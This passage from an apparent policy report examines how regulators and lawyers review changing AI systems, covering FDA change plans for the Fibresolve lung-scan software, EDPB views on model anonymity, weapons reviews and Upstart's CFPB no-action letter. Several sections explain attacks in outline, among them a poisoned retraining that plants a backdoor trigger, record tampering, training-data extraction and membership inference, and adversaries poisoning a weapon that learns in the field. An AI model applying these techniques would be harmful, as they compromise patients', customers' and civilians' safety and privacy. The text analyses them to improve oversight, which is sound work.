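The company trained the new model on the same group of patients as the first, more than 2,000 people, and tested both versions on 300 other patients. The updated software had to meet these limits:

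| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of IPF patients it identifies) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly rules out) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change from version 1 | No loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure | | +3.6 and +1.4 points |

Version 2 passed, but the improvement was small. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, three more than version 1. It could still have passed if it had done slightly worse than version 1, as long as the statistical test ruled out a ten-point loss.

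The overall result also doesn't show how uncertain version 2's specificity is on the scans Fibresolve is meant for, which show the lungs in thin slices. Among the 137 patients with such scans, specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true figure could be below 80%.

Sources disagree about when the FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the original De Novo authorisation in 2024, but the FDA's database lists it with a separate 510(k) clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", dated 7 November 2025. A hospital that wants to rely on a plan should look up the clearance and check which version of the plan it covers.

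### How many devices have plans

Most authorised AI devices do not have a plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the public summaries of 168 devices from 2024 and reports plans for only 28 (16.7%), 15 of which were radiology devices. The share may have risen since, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024.

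The same study found that 91 of the 168 summaries (54.2%) mentioned cybersecurity. The other manufacturers may have given the FDA security information that the summaries omit, but hospitals cannot tell from the summaries what any manufacturer tested.

The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates, though manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Imvaria has published the performance limits and results for Fibresolve but treats the full training procedure as proprietary. Outsiders can therefore check the results against the limits but cannot repeat the update.

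### What section 524B requires

The 2022 law that created change plans also added section 524B, on the security of "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A cloud service like Fibresolve would presumably qualify. The manufacturer has to give the FDA security information when it applies for authorisation, and must:

1. monitor the device for vulnerabilities after release and have a process for disclosing them
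2. provide patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones
3. supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, a hospital could use a bill of materials to check whether any of its devices contained the malicious release. The bill of materials would be little help against a poisoned model, because a model's name and version do not show what it learned in training.

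The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance dates from February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor update to match new rules on quality management. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that the guidance's recommendations are not binding, although the duties in section 524B are.

When a manufacturer wants to modify a device, the FDA separates changes that may affect cybersecurity from changes that are unlikely to. The first group includes new connections, different encryption and a new way of installing updates. The second includes algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections. Manufacturers need to submit less security documentation for the second group.

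This distinction works well for ordinary software, where a new dose formula gives an attacker no new way in, but less well for neural networks, because retraining on poisoned data can plant a backdoor without changing the structure or connections.

### Accuracy limits and attacks

A plan that limits how much clinical accuracy an update can lose does not stop the update from making the software more vulnerable to attack. Suppose an attacker had tampered with Fibresolve's training data so that the new model ruled out IPF whenever a scan contained a certain faint mark. If none of the 300 test scans had the mark, every figure in the table would stay the same. Even if one IPF patient's scan had the mark and the software missed the disease as a result, sensitivity would fall by only 1.2 percentage points.

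New inputs can also create new opportunities for attack. Someone who could edit a patient's record but not the scan could not have influenced version 1. In version 2, that person could change the patient's lung measurement, or delete it, which would make the software use the original model. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report no tests of either attack. Their study compared diagnostic accuracy, so Imvaria may have tested security elsewhere.

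In the appendix to its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent malicious changes to its data and how it will manage and validate cybersecurity when it releases updates, but sets no acceptance criterion for either answer. Because a planned update needs no new application, the FDA does not receive new security documents for it under section 524B, though the manufacturer must still monitor and patch the device.

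A plan could limit how often attacks succeed. For example, a manufacturer might promise to release a retrained model only if a defined set of altered scans changed its diagnosis no more often than they changed the original model's. Section 515C allows the FDA to set "performance requirements" and does not restrict them to clinical accuracy. The test would cover only attacks that someone had anticipated, but the manufacturer would have to run it before every update.

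### Old test data and thin monitoring

Meeting the acceptance criteria shows only how an update performs under the conditions in the test data. Fibresolve's 300 test patients came from two US sites and belonged to a collection dating from 2005 to 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but cannot show how version 2 performs on patients or scanners unlike those in the sample.

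Testing repeated updates on the same data can also let a worse one through. In Imvaria's test, an update that really was ten points worse would have about a 5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer tried 20 such updates and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it, which difficult cases they will test, and how they will keep their data up to date.

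Monitoring after release could catch what the tests miss, but the FDA requires little of it. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, "if not, why is it not necessary?" A manufacturer can therefore propose to do without such a plan. The FDA issued more detailed monitoring recommendations in 2025, but only as draft guidance, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. Monitoring average accuracy would also probably miss an attack on a single patient.

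Supporters reply that requiring a new application for every update would also harm patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that the plans avoid delays to beneficial improvements "without compromising patient safety oversight". This argument is fairly strong for accuracy, because the FDA has reviewed the tests and limits in advance and can act against a manufacturer that ignores them. It is weaker for security unless the plan includes security tests. Regulators elsewhere may soon face the same choice, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

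### Four changes to a scan reader

The FDA does not regulate the bank's assistant, but the same four changes could happen to software that reads chest scans.

These plans are best suited to retraining on new scans. The manufacturer can retrain without a new application if it follows the protocol and meets the limits. A plan may also allow hospitals to have differently trained versions, in which case an attack test at one hospital would provide little evidence about the version at another.

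A plan can cover a new underlying model if it describes the change specifically enough, as Imvaria's addition of a second model shows. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". A manufacturer that rents its model from a supplier would need a contract that keeps the version fixed until the manufacturer has run the tests in its protocol.

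A plan can cover new data sources only within limits. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer could extend it to new smartphones whose cameras met the specification in its plan, but would need a new authorisation to use images from a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention. If a plan allowed the scan reader to connect to a new hospital system, the FDA would have to consider the security of that connection when it reviewed the plan, because the manufacturer would not submit another application before making the change.

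The rules are strictest about new uses. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays so that it can also detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one and uses the same images, but the manufacturer still needs a new authorisation because the plan did not include it. Under FedRAMP, by contrast, an agency could use an unchanged assistant for a new purpose without a new assessment of the service. But the FDA's rule applies only to what the manufacturer offers, so a doctor who used the software for another purpose would not trigger a review.

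### Generative AI

The closest medical equivalent to the bank's assistant would be a chatbot that advised patients or doctors. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by April 2026, when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* appeared. Most of the devices it had authorised used fixed algorithms.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI medical devices, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to assess a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by November and that their advice varied widely.

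Acceptance criteria are harder to write for a chatbot, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Developers often use another language model to judge the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges, and that the discussion paper does not specify the evidence needed for an update that a judge has selected. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such update. The two judge models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used disagreed with each other, which gives some support to this caution.

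## Lawyers' and regulators' opinions on AI systems

The FDA can demand test results before it authorises a change to a medical device. A lawyer who writes an opinion on an AI system usually runs no tests and relies on what the client and its engineers have written.

### The parts of an opinion letter

According to the Boston Bar Association's *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices*, more than 30 American bar associations and other groups approved a statement on customary practice for legal opinion letters in 2008. The Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices (2018) built on that statement and treats a closing opinion as part of the recipient's diligence, the checks a company makes before committing to a deal.

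In the invented letter below, lawyers for the bank with the AI assistant write to Harbour, an invented payments company that wants to offer the assistant to its own customers. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security "appropriate to the risk".

| Line | Part of the letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | You have asked whether the bank's assistant is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and whether its security meets Article 32 of the GDPR. |
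| 2 | Documents examined | We have read the bank's system description, its contract with the model supplier and a penetration test report of 17 August 2026. |
| 3 | Facts assumed | We have assumed, without checking, that these documents are accurate, that the assistant runs version 4 of the supplier's model with no further training, and that it can look up balances but cannot read email or move money. |
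| 4 | Law covered | We cover only the AI Act and the GDPR. |
| 5 | Unqualified conclusion | The assistant, when it answers customers' questions about fees and balances, is not a high-risk system. |
| 6 | Reasoned conclusion | We know of no court decision on similar facts, but for the reasons in our annex a court should find the bank's security appropriate to the risk. |
| 7 | Qualification | We express no view on attacks that the penetration testers did not try. |
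| 8 | Reliance | Only Harbour may rely on this letter, and only for its agreement with the bank. |
| 9 | Date | We give this opinion as of 1 September 2026 and will not update it. |

The lawyers can state line 5 flatly because the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, and answering questions about fees is not among them. Line 6 is a reasoned opinion, in which the lawyers explain how they reached a conclusion that a court might reject. An experienced reader would understand from the word "should" that the lawyers have some doubt. Harbour might miss this, especially as customs differ between countries. A practitioner quoted by Business Law Today described German opinions as reasoned analyses of the law that often reach no conclusion.

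Line 6 also depends heavily on the penetration test. The lawyers judged whether the tested level of security satisfies the law, so good legal reasoning cannot make up for careless testing.

The refusal to update in line 9 is standard. The *Supplement to the Real Estate Finance Opinion Report of 2012* (2016), written for lawyers who handle only part of a property deal, has a section headed "Effective Date; No Obligation to Update". A lawyer paid for one letter can't be expected to watch a client's software for years. If Harbour wants later assurance, it has to negotiate for a new opinion after certain changes and a promise that the bank will report them.

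### What the four changes do to the letter

If the bank fine-tuned the model, the assumption in line 3 that the model has had no further training would be false. The tests would also no longer support line 6, because the testers attacked different weights. Fine-tuning on customers' conversations would also raise the question of whether the bank may lawfully use them for training, which Harbour did not ask in line 1.

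A new underlying model would falsify the version number in line 3 and again leave line 6 without a relevant test.

Connecting the assistant to email and payments would make the last assumption in line 3 false. It would undermine line 6 more than the other changes would, because the law requires more security when the risk is greater. The qualification in line 7 would also matter more, since nobody could have tried to inject a prompt by email before the assistant received email.

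If the assistant were used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, every fact in line 3 could still be true. But this use is not covered by the description in line 5, and the AI Act lists it as high-risk.

### Good faith and liability

An opinion can help the bank show that it took the law seriously. When data protection authorities set a fine under the GDPR, they consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. A bank that gave its lawyers the awkward facts and followed their advice has a better argument than one that did not seek legal advice.

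A lawyer's opinion does not bind courts or regulators. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even though its lawyer had wrongly advised that its conduct was lawful. Only a regulator can give assurance about how it intends to act, for example in a no-action letter.

A legal opinion also helps settle who pays if something goes wrong. Willis (2025) explains in *Managing Professional Liability Risks in Preparing Legal Opinions* that lawyers reduce their own risk through due diligence and customary assumptions and qualifications.

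Suppose the bank had connected the assistant to email a week before the letter and told nobody. If the lawyers had no reason to doubt the system description, Harbour would probably have little claim against them. It would have to claim against the bank, and its claim would be much stronger if the bank had promised in its contract with Harbour that the description was accurate. Harbour should therefore find another way to cover the risk that an assumption in the letter is false.

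### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

Regulators write opinions too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. On 4 September 2024, the Irish authority asked it how the GDPR applies to AI models trained on personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed on 17 December. The Irish authority had put four numbered questions, which come down to three issues:

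1. When is a model trained on personal data anonymous?
2. How can a company show that it has a "legitimate interest" in developing or deploying a model, which would let it use personal data without consent?
3. If a company used personal data unlawfully to develop a model, can anyone lawfully use the model afterwards?

The Opinion has more legal force than a lawyer's letter. National authorities should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, if an authority does not follow such an opinion, another authority concerned or the European Commission can refer the matter to the EDPB, which can make a binding decision. But the Opinion does not bind courts. The EDPB also examined no particular model, so a supplier cannot prove that its own model complies by citing the Opinion, just as a company cannot prove that it meets a security baseline by citing the baseline.

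### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB rejected a general rule that trained models are anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights and be recovered from them. Some developers would like models to be treated as anonymous because they contain numerical weights rather than a list of names.

The EDPB wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". This could be misread as meaning that they never are. The EDPB meant that some are and some are not, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model built to imitate one person's voice from recordings cannot be anonymous. For a model that was not designed to reveal personal data, two things must both be insignificantly likely:

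- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". In slides from April 2025, the EDPB (2025) paraphrased the test as "very unlikely", which may be slightly less strict.

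The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. Suppose the bank trained on conversations with 100,000 customers, and the average chance of extracting a given customer's data was one in 100,000. That could mean 99,999 customers were at no risk and one was certain to be exposed, perhaps because they had a rare surname and a complaint that appeared in fifty conversations.

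The European Data Protection Board considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training may count against the lawfulness of later use.

A company that deploys another company's model, such as the bank, should then appropriately assess whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed if the deployment is riskier.

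### Evidence of resistance to extraction

The EDPB says authorities can assess a claim that a model is anonymous by looking at how the developer chose and filtered the data, how it trained the model, what internal or external audits found, and how the model performed when testers attacked it. A developer that can't document effective measures may breach the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

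The attacks differ in what they reveal. In regurgitation, a model repeats its training text. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs data from the model. Membership inference only shows whether somebody's data was in the training set. One way to do this is to measure the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, because models often assign a higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar new text. Learning that somebody's data was in the training set can itself be harmful. If the bank fine-tuned a model only on conversations with customers in debt, an attacker who learned that a neighbour was in the data would also learn that the neighbour was in debt.

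The EDPB states that success in tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. In a 2023 paper that the EDPB cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output passages of its training data, although it rarely did so in ordinary conversation. Before this finding, a developer that had tested only ordinary questions could have honestly reported good results.

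Differential privacy, which the EDPB also mentions, provides evidence that does not depend on a list of attacks. The developer adds enough random noise during training that no single person's data can change the result much. In the simplest version, a training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

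P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including a customer's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, and this limit holds even against attacks not yet invented. With ε = 8, including the data can make a result up to almost 3,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is very weak. A smaller ε requires more noise, which tends to make the model less useful, so developers have a reason to choose a larger one.

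Retraining also weakens this guarantee. If the bank retrained a model every month on the same customers' conversations, with ε = 1 each time, then under the simplest accounting the values would add up to 12 after a year, and the factor would be more than 160,000. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each round.

### What reopens the question

If the bank fine-tuned its model on past conversations, it could put new personal data into the weights. The supplier's evidence that the original model was anonymous would not cover this data. The bank would also need a legal basis for the training. If it relied on legitimate interest, it would have to identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, show that no less intrusive method would work, and weigh the interest against its customers' rights. Varytimidou notes in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on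 data protection in AI models* that the EDPB confirmed developers can use this basis for training. But customers who complained about a fee might not reasonably expect the bank to train a model on the complaint.

A new underlying model would need its own evidence of anonymity and a new check on how its developer obtained the data. If the assistant had a tool that looks up customers' records, the bank would be processing personal data each time the assistant used it, and the GDPR would apply to those lookups even if the model itself was anonymous.

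A regulator's conclusion about a model can change when the model is redeployed, even if its weights stay the same. The EDPB says authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, since the public may include people with many more ways to attack it. A company that tested a model for its own staff and then opened it to the public would need to test it again.

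The bank would move its assistant the other way, from the public to its staff, which might make extraction less likely. But the new use would raise issues that the EDPB left out of the Opinion, including the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and on using data for a new purpose, both of which could be important for loans.

A new attack can reopen the question of anonymity even if the bank has changed nothing. Authorities have to consider technological developments as well as the technology available at the time, so an attack published in 2026 might invalidate a finding of anonymity from 2024.

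In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority let Meta go ahead with training AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after the company added safeguards such as de-identifying the training data and filtering outputs. It also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. In July 2025, France's authority, the CNIL, published guidance advising developers to attack their own models to test whether they are anonymous. Neither authority declared a particular model anonymous, so developers still have little idea how much evidence they need to show that a model is.

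### Legal reviews of weapons

Military lawyers write opinions on AI systems whose failures can kill people. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not specify how to carry out this review or require countries to publish it. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised countries to review modified weapons too, even those that had already passed a review.

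Among other things, the lawyers ask whether soldiers can use the weapon to attack military targets without also striking civilians indiscriminately. For a weapon that identifies its own targets, the answer depends on its test results and on where soldiers will use it. Suppose its software recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Among 500 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would flag 495 tanks and five civilian vehicles, so 1% of its targets would be civilian. In a city with ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it would flag about ten of each, so about half its targets would be civilian. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same weapon for the first setting and reject it for the second.

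The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected.

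Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The officials must verify that lawyers have completed a preliminary review at the first stage and a full one at the second. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

A modified weapon needs new senior approval if one of these differs so much from before that it falls outside the earlier approval:

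- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where the armed forces intend to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures they expect from an enemy.

This list covers more than most rules for civilian AI do. The directive, unlike FedRAMP's rules, can require another review of a modified weapon solely because its environment or target is new. The list also includes enemy countermeasures, which matter because security depends on the attacker as well as the system.

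In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals required by the US directive on autonomy in weapons systems, including the officials' check that the legal review is complete. The waiver does not appear to cover the separate duty to conduct a legal review, which is in another part of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the directive for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what is appropriate or who decides. The directive also doesn't define when a change is substantial.

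The text may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest update to January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* has since ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. That version was still pending in July 2026, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

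### Weapons that learn after fielding

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is especially hard to review, because lawyers would have to judge behaviour it has not yet learned. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that rewrote its own rules for choosing targets could easily fall into that category.

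The military case for letting weapons software learn after its review is that enemies adapt. If an enemy changes its camouflage or builds better decoys, software frozen at its review will make more mistakes, some of which could kill civilians. The Department of Defense wants weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" and requires tests to confirm that their algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

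If a weapon kept learning after its legal review, an enemy would control some of the data it learned from. The enemy could drive its tanks among delivery vans until the weapon learned to treat vans as targets. An enemy would have good reason to attempt this kind of data poisoning, and the review could not have examined the result.

Engineers can update a weapon quickly without letting it learn by itself. They can collect data in the field, retrain the software elsewhere, test it and then send out the new version. This fits the directive, which requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational tests. A weapon that altered its own weights during a mission could hardly meet that requirement, though the directive does not explicitly ban such weapons.

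Lawyers could also review the learning process in advance, as the FDA does with its change plans. They could approve fixed types of target and maximum error rates, and require the weapon to return to its last approved version if it exceeded those limits. The errors would be hard to measure, however, because nobody may ever establish whether a vehicle destroyed behind enemy lines was a tank. Imvaria, by contrast, could test its update on 300 patients whose diagnoses were known.

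Under the directive, a modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved, so a series of minor updates could together require a new review. Outsiders have little means of checking whether anyone makes this comparison. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon said in March 2019 that it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. By October 2023, officials were no longer giving such a clear answer.

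## Upstart and the consumer bureau's no-action letter

A company that wants more certainty than its lawyers can offer may ask a regulator for a no-action letter, in which the regulator says it does not intend to act against conduct the company has described. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave its first such letter to Upstart, a California lending company, in September 2017, and gave it a second in November 2020. Upstart gave up the second letter halfway through its term so it could change its AI model without waiting for the CFPB to review the change.

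### The model and the law

Upstart runs a platform through which banks lend to consumers. Its model uses education and job history as well as credit history to estimate how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, and predicts the loan's cash flow from those estimates. It then sets an interest rate and a maximum amount, and the applicant gets the loan if the rate is within the partner bank's limits. In 2021, Upstart's partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

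The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. When Upstart held its letters, regulators applied the Act to two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of such a characteristic, or using a variable that is a close proxy for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, explains that a lender can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate business need, unless an alternative would serve the same need with less harm.

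A new variable can therefore create a legal problem even if nobody intends to discriminate. A better modelling technique can too, because it may provide an alternative that did not exist when the lender built its model.

### What the two letters promised

In the 2017 letter, the CFPB said only that its staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against Upstart under the Act. The CFPB could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues its First No-Action Letter* (2017). Upstart had asked for the letter partly because it expected the model to evolve.

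In the firmer second letter, the CFPB (2020) promised that for 36 months it would not take supervisory or enforcement action over alleged discrimination arising from the model. If it ended the letter early, it would not punish Upstart for earlier conduct the letter covered unless Upstart's failure to follow the terms in good faith had caused consumers substantial injury.

The no-action letter covered only unsecured loans and only the model Upstart had described in its application. The CFPB relied on Upstart's account of the facts, expressed no legal conclusion and did not endorse the model. States and borrowers could still sue Upstart.

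In return, Upstart had to follow a risk assessment plan with six main duties:

- notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them
- supply regular documentation, including reports on changes in its customers and in the model's performance
- test the model for adverse effects on particular groups and for accuracy by group, and share the results
- research less discriminatory models that would meet its business needs
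- compare the model with other credit models to see how it affected access to credit
- let the CFPB see the code used to carry out the plan.

The full plan is confidential. Unlike FedRAMP's rules on changes, the published summary does not specify how much notice Upstart had to give or how quickly the CFPB had to respond.

### The 2019 figures

In August 2019, the CFPB published results from the first letter, which compared Upstart's model with a traditional one. Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit* gives the overall figures, and RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) gives those for particular groups:

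| Applicants | Result with Upstart's model |
|---|---|
| All | 27% more approvals, with average annual interest and fees 16% lower |
| Credit scores from 620 to 660 | Approved about twice as often |
| Under 25 | 32% more likely to be approved |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more likely to be approved |

Upstart produced these results by testing its own data, but when it announced them, it introduced the overall figures with "According to the CFPB", which made them sound like the regulator's findings.

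The CFPB also reported that the results for minority, female and older applicants showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis" under Upstart's compliance plan. But this test compared two models rather than two groups of applicants. Suppose a new model raised approvals from 30% to 40% for Black applicants and from 40% to 55% for white applicants. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would have grown from 10 to 15 percentage points.

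### Eight weeks in 2022

Upstart told the CFPB on 13 April 2022 that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. On 27 May, Upstart applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which would make it expire three days later. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter immediately, and ended it by order on 8 June.

Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate "during a period of significant economic change". According to RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022), it also told the CFPB that volatile credit markets would probably require more urgent revisions. This reason is plausible, because a lender whose model underestimates defaults makes more bad loans each day it waits to revise the model. The letter had also become less valuable to Upstart because the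 CFPB had just announced that it would put less emphasis on arrangements with individual companies.

In its order, the CFPB stressed that it "has never endorsed Upstart's model", according to Banking Dive. It also admitted, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, that it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model violated the Act. The CFPB feared that the public would mistake the letter for a finding of compliance, so it thought that keeping the letter in force would require closer scrutiny of the model and every change to it. It agreed that this scrutiny would prevent Upstart from making quick decisions.

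By then, Upstart had held no-action letters for almost five years. The CFPB's admission is consistent with the letters' disclaimers, but investors and partner banks could easily have assumed that the regulator had examined the model more thoroughly. Upstart's shares began trading 16 days after the second letter. In its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the CFPB wrote that outside observers appeared to have taken the first letter as an endorsement.

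The published terms required Upstart to notify the CFPB of a change but not to get its approval. But the CFPB's promise covered the model as described in the application, so Upstart could not be sure the promise would still apply after a large change. In practice, Upstart had to wait for the CFPB or risk losing the letter's protection.

### What the independent monitor tested

Another review of the model had begun the day after the CFPB issued the second letter. Upstart accepted Relman Colfax as an independent monitor in an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation. The Center had argued that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

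Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them instead by graduates' average income, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest. The monitor therefore tested a different version of the model from the one that had prompted the complaint.

To measure disparities in approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio:

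ratio = share of the group approved ÷ share of the comparison group approved.

The monitor treated a statistically significant disparity as large enough to investigate if the ratio of approval rates was below 0.90. For example, a lender that approved 44% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants would have a ratio of 0.88. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Upstart calculated the 2022 ratio itself. The public reports do not give the exact ratios.

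Differences in interest rates were too small to require investigation under the monitor's method. The monitor also found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not test the combinations of variables that the model creates internally.

Relman Colfax did not conclude that Upstart had broken the law, and noted that such disparities are common in credit models. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the disparities were "an industry-wide challenge".

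The monitor then looked for alternative models that would reduce the disparity without losing too much accuracy. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which reflects predictions of both default and early repayment. Two of the alternatives show the trade-off:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
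| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's original model predicted borrowers' behaviour correctly, which Relman Colfax knew to be untrue. Model 2 was as good as the original at predicting default alone, and the monitor would probably have recommended it. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same methods to test future updates and look for alternatives.

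### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. The monitor estimated that the original model's average error score had a standard error of 10 points, so the score could easily vary by that much between samples. The monitor would accept an alternative whose average score was no more than 10 points worse. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same samples and tested whether one was consistently less accurate.

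If an alternative model scored five points worse than the original on every sample, Upstart would count it as less accurate because the difference never varied. The monitor would still accept it if five points was within the original model's normal variation.

Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, because it tests both models on the same samples, whether easy or difficult. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. In one of the monitor's experiments, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Relman Colfax interpreted this cautiously, because data from the later period had influenced the choice of variables for the alternative. However, Upstart typically updated its model only if the average gain was at least one point, so it evidently valued even small gains.

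In its final report, also called *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax said Upstart had adopted nearly all its recommendations and improved the tests it ran before every model update. But Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's standard for accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. It warned, however, that lenders would rarely adopt fairer models if these had to be exactly as accurate as the originals, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

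### Reviews that finish too late

Neither the CFPB nor the monitor could keep up with Upstart's changes. The monitor had Upstart's cooperation and access to its data, but ten months passed between the monitor's second and third reports, partly because protecting confidential information slowed the tests. If a company updated its model every three months, a ten-month review would describe a model three versions old.

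A reviewer can avoid this by approving the procedure for testing updates instead of each update, as the FDA does with change plans for medical devices. The monitor recommended something similar, but without an agreed acceptance criterion, so Upstart could follow most of the procedure and still reject alternatives that the monitor would have accepted. Upstart would also run the tests itself, so someone else would need to check them periodically. Relman Colfax had not validated Upstart's newest technique for finding fairer models when the monitorship ended.

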